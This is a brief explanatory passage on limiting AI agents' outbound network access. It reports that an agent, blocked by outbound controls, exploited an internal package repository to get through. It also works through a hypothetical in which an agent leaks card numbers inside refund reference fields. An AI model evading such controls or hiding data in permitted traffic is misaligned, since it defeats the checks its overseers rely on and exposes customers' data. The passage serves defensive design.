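Somebody has to maintain the list of approved addresses, and an agent that needs a new web page or software package has to wait for an update. OpenAI avoided some of this work and delay by supplying packages through its internal repository. But on 9 July, after the outbound controls blocked an agent's connection, the agent exploited that repository to get through. A company therefore also needs to restrict what each approved service can forward.

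An outbound limit also can't detect customer data inside permitted traffic. A needs to reach the payments service, so the limit has to allow that traffic. Suppose each refund includes an 18-character reference that the recipient can read. A could put a 16-digit card number in each reference, so the 18 refunds it sent between 01:00 and 01:03 could have disclosed 18 card numbers. The payments service could prevent this by generating the reference from the invoice on file, but A could then no longer use that field to explain a refund to a customer.
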